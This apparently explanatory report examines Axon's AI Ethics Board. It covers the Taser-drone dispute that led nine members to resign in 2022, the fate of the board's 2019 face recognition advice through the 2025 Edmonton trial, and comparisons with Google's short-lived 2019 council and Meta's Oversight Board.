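# Lessons from Axon's AI Ethics Board for corporate AI ethics oversight

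## What was Axon's AI Ethics Board, and why did most of its members resign?

Axon Enterprise is an American company that sells weapons, cameras and software to the police. It was founded in 1993, is based in Scottsdale, Arizona, and until 2017 was named after its best-known product, the Taser, a weapon that shoots barbed probes into a person and makes their muscles contract with an electric current. About 94 percent of American police agencies issue Tasers, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). Axon is also the country's largest producer of body-worn cameras, and it runs Evidence.com, an online service where police store footage and other digital evidence. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the company expected revenue of more than $1.5 billion that year.

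In 2018 Axon set up an advisory AI ethics board, a group of outside experts appointed to comment on the company's products, with no power to stop them. In June 2022, nine of its twelve members resigned, days after Axon announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones for schools. Those nine wrote *Axon's Project ION*, which is the fullest account of what the board discussed but gives only their side.

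### How Axon built the board

The board's purpose was to advise Axon on policing technologies that use AI, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). It had eleven members at that point, including computer scientists, lawyers and people with careers in law enforcement. Axon picked the first members itself, consulting some of them as it went. Existing members then suggested and ratified later ones. Some members disliked having a board that perpetuated itself, and by 2019 they were discussing a more orderly way to nominate people.

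Axon paid travel expenses and gave each member $5,000 a year, plus a $5,000 honorarium for every full meeting. With two full meetings a year, that came to at most $15,000. Some members kept the honorarium, some gave it to charity and some refused it.

The staff came from the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University School of Law that works for democratic accountability in policing. Axon asked it to take on the job partly because board members felt their meetings were making too little progress. The centre's staff drafted agendas, led discussions and reviewed Axon's briefings in advance. By June 2019, Axon had given the centre $20,000 towards its costs. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and, as the Policing Project (2023) noted, chaired it.

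Axon employees with ethical concerns about a product could go to an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command or to an ombudsperson from the board, Tracy Ann Kosa. The board offered to hear such concerns without attributing them to anyone.

The board had no power, but Axon made written commitments to it in six operating principles on consultation and access to information. In the first, Axon undertook to give the board an opportunity to discuss the pros and cons of any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to discuss ethically troubling products with the board before launching them. The other five concerned information about the tools for overseeing Axon's products in use, the logic of its algorithms, the data behind them and their possible biases, the inputs each algorithm used, and data security. Axon did not promise to follow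 the board's advice, or to hold a product back until the board had reached a view. Still, in the first year it kept to the principles so thoroughly that its presentations took up the meetings, and members had to ask for briefings in advance to leave time for deliberation.

Many of the people Axon wanted on the board never joined. On 26 April 2018, the month of the board's first meeting, about forty civil rights and civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, sent the board an open letter. They asked it to treat certain products as unethical to sell under any conditions, especially real-time face recognition (software that matches a face in an image to a named person in a database) on body-camera video. They wanted Axon to do everything it could to limit misuse by its customers, including writing contracts that would let it withdraw a product, and they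 wanted the board to review all of Axon's digital products, not only those that used AI. They also wrote that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of police violence and mass incarceration.

Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice community, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The board printed the letter in full in its first report, said it regretted the refusals, and conceded that its membership was less diverse than it should be. The gap narrowed somewhat when Jennifer Lynch and Chris Harris later joined. Lynch directed surveillance litigation at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups behind the letter, and Harris was from the Austin Justice Coalition. Friedman recalled in The Record's *Axon still wants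 to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that outsiders often attacked board members for working with Axon at all. Members put up with this because they thought Axon was listening, and it had listened on some matters, the best known being face recognition on body cameras.

### Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board it planned to develop ION, a Taser module that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. The board studied the idea for more than a year. A subcommittee did the research, met Axon's staff and drafted recommendations for the full board.

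Several members thought some uses, such as crowd control at protests and patrolling the border, should not even be discussed. With Axon's agreement, the board considered only the use it found most compelling, which was replacing a gun when police face an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually have to stand closer than that to hit reliably, so they often use a gun, which works from further away. A Taser on a drone could take the gun's place without putting an officer in danger, and the person might survive. According to Friedman, every member saw the attraction, and those with police careers described shootings in their own departments that such a device might have prevented. Police had already used an armed robot in 2016, when the Dallas police ended a standoff by sending a bomb-disposal robot to kill the suspect with explosives.

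The members did not want to argue about armed drones in the abstract, so they first designed the safest pilot programme they could think of and then asked whether even that should go ahead. Their conditions were demanding:

- ION would never carry a firearm, and a human would decide on each shot. An operator could not give the drone a standing order, for instance to fire on anyone holding a gun.
- The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with policy.
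- The officer would have to be at the scene and, unless this was unsafe, to have both the drone and the suspect in view.
- The drone would film every incident from start to finish, and the public would later be able to see the footage, with redactions.
- A police agency would need authorisation from its legislature as well as a written policy of its own. One member thought the policy alone would do.
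- Axon would vet its customers and keep the means to disable the drones of any agency that misused them.

Axon also agreed to pay for a review of the research on whether Tasers lead police to use more force or less. Only three of the studies provided evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10 percent after officers received Tasers and the use of guns did not fall, though the number of incidents came down after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. A British study found that officers used force 23 percent more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, but the Tasers were not assigned at random, and the more aggressive officers may have signed up first. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of heavier force, but in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. These findings are thin support for ION, whose whole justification was that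 it would replace bullets, but they don't refute the idea either, because ION was meant for people an ordinary Taser cannot reach.

The board voted eight to four in May 2022 to advise against the pilot, even though members assumed that Axon would implement all the safeguards. Friedman called the meeting the board's most fraught.

The four in favour first considered that police in the United States had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year, and that a remote Taser might reduce that number substantially. They took the ethical problems seriously but thought the safeguards addressed them well enough to justify a trial in a few cities. Some of them put great weight on the requirement that elected representatives authorise any use.

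The eight members against did not dispute the benefit, and they accepted that Axon was willing to build in safeguards, but they doubted that the safeguards would hold in American policing as it is. A written policy restrains officers only if their agency enforces it, and many agencies do not. Officers have little to fear from the courts, because qualified immunity blocks civil suits unless the officer violated clearly established law, and agencies nearly always pay the settlements. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Vetting them would not be enough, since officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another; a study of Florida found just under 1,100 such officers employed in an average year. As the first seller of armed drones, Axon might set a high standard, or it might open the way for less scrupulous competitors. Some members also feared that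 spending on new weapons would leave less money for alternatives to a police response, for example when someone is in a mental health crisis.

So the two camps largely agreed about the device but disagreed about the agencies that would buy it. The majority's case seems stronger against selling ION widely than against a small pilot, because a pilot in carefully chosen cities might have supplied the evidence that the research review could not find. The majority answered that the pilot assumed an ideal agency, and that if it succeeded, Axon could then sell the product to agencies nothing like that one.

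### The announcement of 2 June 2022

Axon had agreed that the board would publish a report on its decision, and members were just beginning to write it. They had not yet had a chance to explain their reasons to Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive. On 24 May, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, while police officers waited in the building for more than an hour.

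Late on Tuesday 31 May, Friedman called an emergency video meeting after an Axon employee emailed him that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to react, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman later told The Markup that he begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which the operating principles required.

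On Thursday 2 June, Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development" of a remotely operated Taser drone meant to incapacitate a gunman within sixty seconds. A working prototype was due in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Near the end of the press release, Axon disclosed that most of the board had advised against police use of such drones, and it asked the board to reconsider the matter in light of the recent shootings.

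The plan was very different from the one the board had voted on. In that earlier plan, an officer at the scene would be facing an armed person, and a supervisor would unlock the weapon. Axon now proposed to install drones in school buildings in advance and give remote operators access to the schools' camera networks. Smith told the BBC, in *US shootings*, that these operators might be police departments, federal agencies or people at Axon itself. He had described a similar system in a 2019 book, and the board had once touched on school shootings as a possible use, but it had never evaluated that use or designed safeguards for it. Members also thought the idea would not work, because gunmen shut doors behind them and often wear body armour, which a Taser cannot penetrate. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

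The board wrote a statement the same day, and Axon posted it on Twitter. DroneDJ's *Axon begins Taser drone development amid backlash from ethics advisory board* (2022) reproduced long passages of it. Members called the announcement "deeply regrettable". They acknowledged that they had disagreed about police use of drones, but they were unanimous about how Axon had handled the school proposal.

Smith defended himself in interviews and in an online question session on 3 June. He told the Associated Press, in reporting carried by Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that the police response at Uvalde had left him "catastrophically disappointed". He said that if he waited six months, people would forget the pain and think mostly about what could go wrong. He denied ignoring the board and said its public dissent proved that it was "not a whitewash".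 In the question session, which Protocol reported, he explained why the board had no governing rights. He wanted it to bring in views sceptical of the police. If it could bind the company, he said, he would have to balance it with members who held the opposite view, which would defeat its purpose. He also said the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone.

That last argument has some merit, since a company may well choose different people to criticise it than to make its decisions. It explains why the board had no veto, but not why it got two days' notice. Friedman asked what the emergency was, given that Axon would have nothing to deliver for a couple of years even on its own most optimistic timetable. Smith's reasons tend to support Friedman's point, because a few weeks of consultation would have delayed the product very little, and Smith's concern was that he would lose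 the public's attention by waiting.

The resigning members said Axon had broken its promise. The operating principles, as the board published them in 2019, leave a little room for doubt, because Axon had promised to discuss products before "launching" them, and it launched nothing on 2 June. But Axon had also promised the board an opportunity to discuss risky technologies it was still "considering". Drones in schools were certainly one of those, and Axon emailed the board only after making up its mind, which left little opportunity for discussion.

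### The resignations and the pause

In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), dated 6 June, the nine wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They said Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. For years they had warned it against real-time, persistent surveillance, and it now proposed to surround schools with cameras. They saw no realistic chance that the drones would solve the problem of mass shootings, and many of them felt that the company was trading on the tragedies in Uvalde and in Buffalo, New York, where a gunman had attacked a supermarket in May.

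They also wrote that they had joined knowing the board was only advisory, and that Axon had rejected their advice before. Losing the argument over ION was therefore not enough to make them leave, and at least one of those who resigned had supported police drones, since only eight members had voted against the pilot and nine resigned. She was Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago, who told The Record that the school plan seemed to her fanciful and not thought through.

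Press reports differ on the size of the board. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen members, a figure probably taken from the press release announcing the resignations, the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). The former members' report gives twelve, which fits a vote of eight to four.

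Board members decided to resign shortly before Axon paused the project, and their formal statement followed the pause. This order matters when judging whether the resignations led to the pause. The signed statement is dated Monday, 6 June, and the Associated Press also placed the pause on Monday, which would leave the order unclear. But according to an earlier Reuters report, which Al Arabiya ran as *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), Axon announced the pause on Sunday, 5 June, after board member Wael Abd-Almageed had told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith evidently knew about the resignations, because in the announcement he called it unfortunate that some members had "chosen to withdraw" before Axon could address their technical questions.

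That order of events is consistent with what Friedman and colleagues later wrote, that Axon paused the work "in light of these resignations", but it does not prove that the resignations caused the pause. Smith attributed the pause to "feedback", and by Sunday he had faced three days of public criticism, beginning with the board's own dissent. He admitted that Axon had moved quickly and now described a Taser drone in schools as "an idea, not a product", but he did not say that Axon had given up the idea. The board disbanded shortly afterwards.

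## Did the board's advice and public reports change what Axon did?

The board had advised Axon for four years before the quarrel over drones, with some success by its members' account. Outsiders can check only part of that account because members had signed limited non-disclosure agreements. The Axon AI Ethics Board explained in 2019 that members could speak freely about a technology once Axon had made it public. They kept everything about a product confidential while it was in development, and it stayed confidential if Axon never brought it to production. The board thought its advice did the most good early on, when Axon could still drop or redesign a product cheaply, and it believed it had changed what Axon chose to develop. But if Axon dropped an unannounced product on their advice, members could not describe it. They also could not complain publicly if Axon ignored their advice about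 a product still in development.

### Face recognition in 2019

Axon was openly interested in face recognition when it set up the board, and in May 2018 it was exploring real-time face recognition for its body cameras, according to WYSU's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). The board spent more time on this than on any other technology. Members questioned Axon about how an algorithm would perform on a body camera, and worked through three uses they expected to be among the less controversial: identifying a driver who has forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three proved more difficult than they first appeared. In the driver's case, members did not know how often the problem came up and doubted that asking for consent would protect anyone, since people stopped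 by the police may not feel free to refuse.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". It left open whether anything could ever justify that use, and promised to return to the question once the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It also set several other conditions:

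- Developers should have evidence of real benefits before anyone discussed costs or adoption.
- No jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process in which the public could object.
- The product itself should limit what police can do with it, so that an agency could not buy it for one purpose and use it for another.
- Developers should state how often the system matches the wrong person (false positives) and how often it misses the right one (false negatives), because a single accuracy figure hides the difference.
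- Any assessment should take policing as it is. Most open warrants in the United States, for example, are for minor offences.

The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products, whether for body cameras or for Evidence.com. Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported that Axon decided only not to commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time". This promise did not cover development or Evidence.com, so the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board* is generous in saying that Axon agreed to the recommendation.

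Axon may have had reasons other than the board's advice to keep face recognition off its body cameras. Smith had already told investors in 2018 that the technology was too inaccurate for them, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon had also assured the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and its cameras' batteries could not have powered continuous scanning through a shift. Meanwhile, legislators in California and Massachusetts were considering bills against police face recognition. A company could also hold back without an ethics board. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press in December 2025 that it could add face recognition to police cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people.

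Axon therefore gave up something it was not ready to sell and might soon have been forbidden to sell in California. The board probably contributed most by turning a technical doubt into a public refusal on ethical grounds that others could cite. On the day of the announcement, the ACLU of Northern California, the civil liberties group behind the California bill, cited Axon's decision in support of the bill in *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. The refusal lasted more than six years, including more than three after the board disbanded.

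### Licence plates, social media and advice on how Axon worked

The board wrote its second report after Axon announced that it intended to make automated licence plate readers, camera systems that read and record the plates of passing cars. The board considered these readers badly under-regulated, but it did not advise Axon against making them. It made 15 recommendations for keeping the benefits while reducing the harm to privacy and civil liberties. Axon went ahead, and in 2020 the board reviewed Fleet 3, Axon's camera system for police cars. The launch did not in itself go against the board's advice, but it is weak evidence of influence because Axon already wanted to sell plate readers. The board's effect depends on how many of the 15 recommendations Axon built in, which is much harder for an outsider to judge than whether a product exists.

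The board's report for 2020 also covered a tool for collecting evidence from social media and web pages. Axon withdrew the tool, and the members who resigned in 2022 credited the board. If they were right, this is better evidence of the board's influence than the face recognition case, because Axon had already built the tool. But the evidence that the board caused the withdrawal is mainly the members' own account, and Axon may have had commercial or legal reasons.

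Much of the board's other advice was unsolicited and concerned how Axon worked. At the board's suggestion, Axon began training its employees about implicit bias. Axon's staff also liked the idea of products that would make policing more transparent, and of in-house checklists based on the board's method for weighing a product's benefits and costs. In June 2019 the board was still waiting to see whether Axon would act on either idea.

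A larger change may have been in how Axon saw its responsibility for what customers did. In the first meetings, in 2018, Axon said it could not dictate police policies or feasibly watch for misuse. The board kept disputing this. By 2022, when members debated Project ION, they could assume that Axon would vet the agencies buying it and disable the drones of any agency that misused them. Axon never had to carry out those safeguards, so nobody knows how firmly it would have applied them.

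ION is also the best-documented case of Axon going against the board's advice. The resigning members wrote that the company had rejected their advice before, but they gave no examples.

### The Edmonton trial

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, in Alberta, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. No police force had tested Axon's system before, according to a police statement carried by the Municipal Information Network (2025). Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, in daylight only, and the trial was due to end that month. The software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for instance as violent, armed or likely to escape, and for 724 more with at least one serious criminal warrant. Officers received no alerts, and trained staff checked the possible matches later.

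Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that Axon paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that since then the technology had become significantly more accurate and oversight had become clearer. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a launch. Axon had continued to study face recognition in the laboratory after 2019, which did not break its promise because the board had urged it to work on reducing bias. Axon now wanted to learn how the technology performed on the street, starting outside the United States and applying the lessons to later tests, including American ones.

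Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told the Associated Press that he wanted to see the evidence of improvement and that Axon should publish its evaluations. He objected to Axon and the police going ahead without rigorous scientific testing or a debate among local legislators, not to pilot programs as such. He said the decision should not be made by police agencies alone, "and certainly not by vendors".

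The trial met some of the 2019 conditions better than others. Smith gave no accuracy figures, and Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy disproportionately for people with darker skin. The board had called such disparities "a complete non-starter". Axon did not show that its system worked equally well for everyone, and its own statement suggests that it did not, though face recognition may well have improved a great deal in six years.

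Axon does not make its own recognition software, and at first it would not name the supplier. CBC News obtained documents and emails showing that it was Corsight AI, an Israeli company, and reported them in *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, Essex Police in England temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an initial assessment raised the possibility of demographic bias, though the British Standards Institution has certified the company's systems after an independent assessment.

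Axon came closer to the board's view on which kind of error matters more. The board had suggested that false positives might be the greater worry in law enforcement, because an officer who expects a dangerous person may treat an innocent one badly. Smith promised to tune the system to avoid false positives, even if it then missed some people on the list, but he did not publish a target rate.

Axon also promised to immediately discard any detection that did not resemble someone on the list, which is similar to the board's wish for cameras that kept no images. But each police agency draws up its own list, and the board had feared that agencies would expand the technology beyond its original purpose. The list of 724 people with serious warrants resembles the "most wanted" list that members had discussed, and limiting it to serious cases addresses their worry about minor offences. The other list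 is almost nine times as long, and police can add someone to it without a warrant.

As evidence of benefits, Smith cited police leaders who call face recognition a "game-changer" and polls, including one in which 78 percent of American adults thought it could help find missing people. Such polls measure what people expect from the technology, not what it achieves. The trial could not have supplied much better evidence. It mainly tested whether the hardware and software worked, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, and officers on patrol never acted on a match.

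The trial did worst on open approval. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the plan in September 2025 and did not object, since the trial was only a test to collect data. This was outside review, but it fell well short of the public process the board had called for. The police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, on the day they announced the trial, and the cameras were in use by the next day. McLeod said the force should have had her approval first and that there was "no exception in the act for pilots". The police answered that the regulations required them only to submit an assessment, not to wait for a reply. The provincial government told Global News that police services decide for themselves whether and how to test new technology (*‘Need to do things differently’*, 2026).

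Describing the trial as research answers some of these objections. A field test is a sensible way to find out how well the software works in poor light and cold weather, and people on the list faced little risk while officers received no alerts. But a research purpose does not excuse the lack of openness, because consulting the public beforehand would not have spoiled the experiment.

The police had published no results by April 2026. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and they had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January, though Biometric Update could not confirm whether they got the extension. Ben Henderson, the Police Commission's chair, said the force would report on the trial before going further. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that McLeod was still reviewing the project. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen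 Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada.

Axon has not said that face recognition is coming to its products, and Axon (2026) did not mention it when announcing its next camera, the Body 5, on 24 October 2026. The announcement described a lens for scanning driving licences and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, enough to run AI features the company has yet to develop.

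The trial did not technically break Axon's 2019 promise, since Axon was not selling anything and had promised to hold back only "at this time". But Axon had not committed to meeting the board's conditions before it resumed, and the board that was going to revisit the question no longer existed when Axon decided on its own to go ahead.

### What became of the reports

The board published three reports while it existed, and the resigning members published a fourth, on Project ION, in January 2023. They could publish it after leaving, with the product still unfinished, because Axon had agreed to a report before they resigned and had made the technology public by announcing the drone in June 2022. Under the terms described in 2019, that announcement probably freed members to discuss the technology and to publish the safeguards they had designed, the arguments on both sides and the vote. If Axon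 had quietly shelved ION after the vote, the agreements alone would have kept all of that private.

The Markup found that by September 2023 the board's reports and recommendations appeared to be gone from Axon's website, and that the address that had hosted them led to Smith's letter about pausing the drone. The public can still read them because the Policing Project, which had drafted them, kept copies on its own site.

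The people known to have used the reports are mostly critics and journalists. Gideon Christian, who holds a research chair in AI and law at the University of Calgary, wrote in the Edmonton Journal that it was "baffling and risky" for the city to try what Axon's own experts had warned against, as Biometric Update reported. The Associated Press also compared the trial with the board's conclusion. This scrutiny did not stop the trial, but it forced Axon to defend a change of position rather than present face recognition as just another feature. Smith opened his announcement with the 2019 decision, but described it as Axon's own and did not mention the board.

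### The new council and the drone

In September 2022 Axon set up the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council (EEAC), a panel of academics and community leaders that advises it on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it when The Markup looked into it in 2023. Friedman, an outsider, had chaired the old board. In 2023 Axon's website had no reports by the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the company declined to make members available for interviews.

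Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding in Edmonton "with insights from" the council and the company's community impact teams. He did not say what the council had advised or whether any members had disagreed, so outsiders cannot tell whether its advice changed the trial. In 2022, by contrast, Axon disclosed in a press release that most of the old board opposed police use of Taser drones.

Axon resumed work on the armed drone, or may never have fully stopped. In April 2023 it described robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons as an early concept worth exploring, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. Sky-Hero already sold a device, for use on some of its machines, that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

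The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon investor that promotes nonviolent ways of dealing with conflict, submitted a proposal asking shareholders to vote to end the drone work. The foundation complained that Smith had announced the drone without meaningful input from the ethics board, a separate community coalition or Axon's own vice president for community impact. It added that the EEAC had since replaced both the board and the coalition, and that Smith still did not commit to heeding the new council's advice. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone in place of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings. The company did not share the analysis behind that figure when The Markup asked about it.

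Axon originally promised a full Taser drone system for 2024. In September 2023 a spokesperson said that the company was still exploring the idea but had nothing to sell. Quartr's *Axon Enterprise (AXON) TD Cowen's 54th Annual Technology, Media & Telecom Conference*, a brief summary of a 2026 investor event, still lists Taser drones for responding to mass shootings among Axon's research concepts. The resignations may have contributed to the delay, but so may the difficulty of building a drone that can get through a closed door and stop a gunman in body armour.

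## How do Google's 2019 council and Meta's Oversight Board compare with Axon's board?

Axon's board had a written promise that it would be consulted, but no power to stop a product. Google's 2019 council had neither that promise nor that power. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions on a narrow class of questions, meaning the company has committed in advance to carry them out.

### Google's council

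Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would consider some of the most complex questions arising under Google's AI Principles, the ethical charter it published in June 2018. His examples were face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

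Walker, who ran Google's global affairs, named eight members. Five were academics: the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI ethics specialist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank; and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull.

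The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Walker did not promise that Google would show the council products before launch, respond to its advice or follow it. However, Bryson (2019) recalled in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that members were going to spend a whole day testing a draft policy on face recognition, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them.

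On 1 April a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter asking Google to remove James, whose views it called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). The group argued that appointing her endorsed those views. Within days, the number of employees who had signed rose from about 500 to nearly 2,500; the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 employees. Gibbens's appointment reopened an old dispute inside Google about military uses of its AI, according to a Vox article that Common Dreams (2019) quoted.

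Acquisti withdrew, saying the council was not "the right forum" for him to do this work, Business Insider reported. Bryson stayed, and defended her decision by saying she knew worse about one of the other members than about James. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement, saying the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it. The council had existed for nine days and had never met.

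The simplest explanation for the council's closure is that Google chose members its own staff would not accept. This fits the events well, since the petition was about James and not about the council's powers. It doesn't explain why Google closed the whole council instead of replacing her, though Google may have feared that removing her would start another dispute, this time with conservatives.

Others blamed the council's design. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in AI Business's *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, argued that boards like Google's seemed ill-equipped to make progress on hard questions. The council had no defined powers, and Google broke no commitment by closing it. Without powers or procedures to examine, outsiders had little to judge the council by except its members, so the two explanations partly support each other.

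Axon's board could not stop a product either, and about forty civil rights groups objected to its remit and membership in its first month, yet it lasted four years. Weakness alone therefore does not explain why Google's council ended in nine days. The obvious difference is that Google's critics worked for Google. They had leverage over the company that the council never had, and they used it to end the council before anyone could judge its advice.

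According to Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), Piper wanted Google's next council to make its recommendations in public, and wanted Google to say whether it had followed them and why. Facebook was already designing a body that would work roughly like that.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced in 2018 that it would set up an outside body to review its decisions about what people may post. This body, the Oversight Board, chose its first cases in October 2020 and began issuing decisions in January 2021. It has 21 members from around the world. Facebook picked the first four co-chairs and then chose the other founding members with them. The trustees who manage the board's money formally appoint members.

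That money sits in an irrevocable trust. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, Meta decides how much to pay in but cannot take back what it has committed if it dislikes a ruling. Axon had no such trust and paid its board's members directly.

A case goes through several steps:

1. A user of Facebook, Instagram or Threads who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post, or to leave one up, first appeals to Meta.
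2. If that fails, the user can appeal to the board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
3. The board selects a small number of cases. Sometimes Meta then changes its mind, and the board publishes a short summary decision on the original mistake.
4. In the other cases, members invite public comments, put questions to Meta, and consider whether its decision was in line with its own rules, its values and its human rights commitments. They can speed this up in an emergency.
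5. The board upholds or overturns the decision. Under its charter, the founding document that sets out its powers, Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law.
6. The board usually adds recommendations about Meta's rules and how it enforces them. Meta must answer these publicly within 60 days, but it may refuse them.

Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion, which is guidance on a general question and does not bind the company.

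The Oversight Board's binding decisions matter to the people concerned. In a 2026 case listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the board required Meta to take down an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness. But the video was part of a series of similar posts across social media, and a ruling on one post does not determine what Meta does about the rest.

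### The suspension of Donald Trump

The board's best-known case began on 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Facebook removed two posts in which Trump sympathised with the rioters and repeated his claim that the election had been stolen, and it blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. On 21 January, the day after Trump left office, Facebook referred the case to the board and also asked for advice on suspending political leaders.

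On 5 May the board upheld the original block, because the posts had praised people engaged in violence while the danger continued. It objected to the indefinite suspension, since Facebook's rules contained no such penalty and the company had given no criteria for ending it. Facebook had in effect asked the board to decide whether Trump could return. The board refused, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty that fitted its own rules.

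In June Facebook set the suspension at two years from 7 January, after which it would reconsider the risk to public safety. It restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. The binding decision forced Facebook to replace an open-ended penalty with a defined one, but Facebook chose the length and decided for itself whether to let Trump back.

The board also depended on Facebook for the facts. It asked 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven, including some about how its design had affected the reach of Trump's posts.

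The advice that came with the ruling took longer to have an effect. The Oversight Board recommended a policy on crises, and says Meta created a crisis protocol in August 2022. Meta uses it to decide when a situation is dangerous enough to justify stricter moderation. The protocol may have mattered more than the ruling on Trump because it applies to everyone, but Meta was free to reject the recommendation.

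### How much Meta carries out

The board issued 65 decisions in 2024, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). It received 558,235 appeals, or roughly 8,600 per decision. Nearly half of the decisions (31) were summary decisions, in which Meta reversed itself after the board picked the post. That suggests selection for review can itself prompt Meta to change a decision, but also that many of Meta's original decisions were plain errors that a second look could have caught.

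The share of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta has adopted depends on who is counting and what they count. By August 2025 the board had made 317 recommendations, and it classed 74 percent as implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does. Its five-year report made a much stronger claim, that Meta had "implemented" 75 percent of more than 300. The earlier wording is safer. The board tries to verify what Meta tells it. Its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that it separates changes demonstrated by published information from those that Meta only reports, but the headline percentage combines the two.

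Meta tracks its own progress on the Oversight Board's recommendations. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. An appendix by Meta covers 89 of them and lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and 2 as needing no further updates. The "in progress" label is generous, because Meta's public table, *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), also applies it to proposals that the company is still "assessing" and has not agreed to carry out.

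Some recommendations have clearly changed how Meta works. The board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. These reviews had let harmful posts stay up for days. Meta later reported that it cut the time taken to resolve 90 percent of the reviews by 96 percent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

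Another recommendation shows how little "implemented" can mean. In 2023 the board asked Meta to develop a framework for evaluating how it protects elections and to report publicly on the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done so, but the board noted that it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked, according to the Oversight Board (2026). Shortly before the midterm elections, Meta had just mistakenly removed the Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement. It had also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election.

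### The policy change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its moderation since the board began work. It replaced its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, particularly on immigration and gender, and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations.

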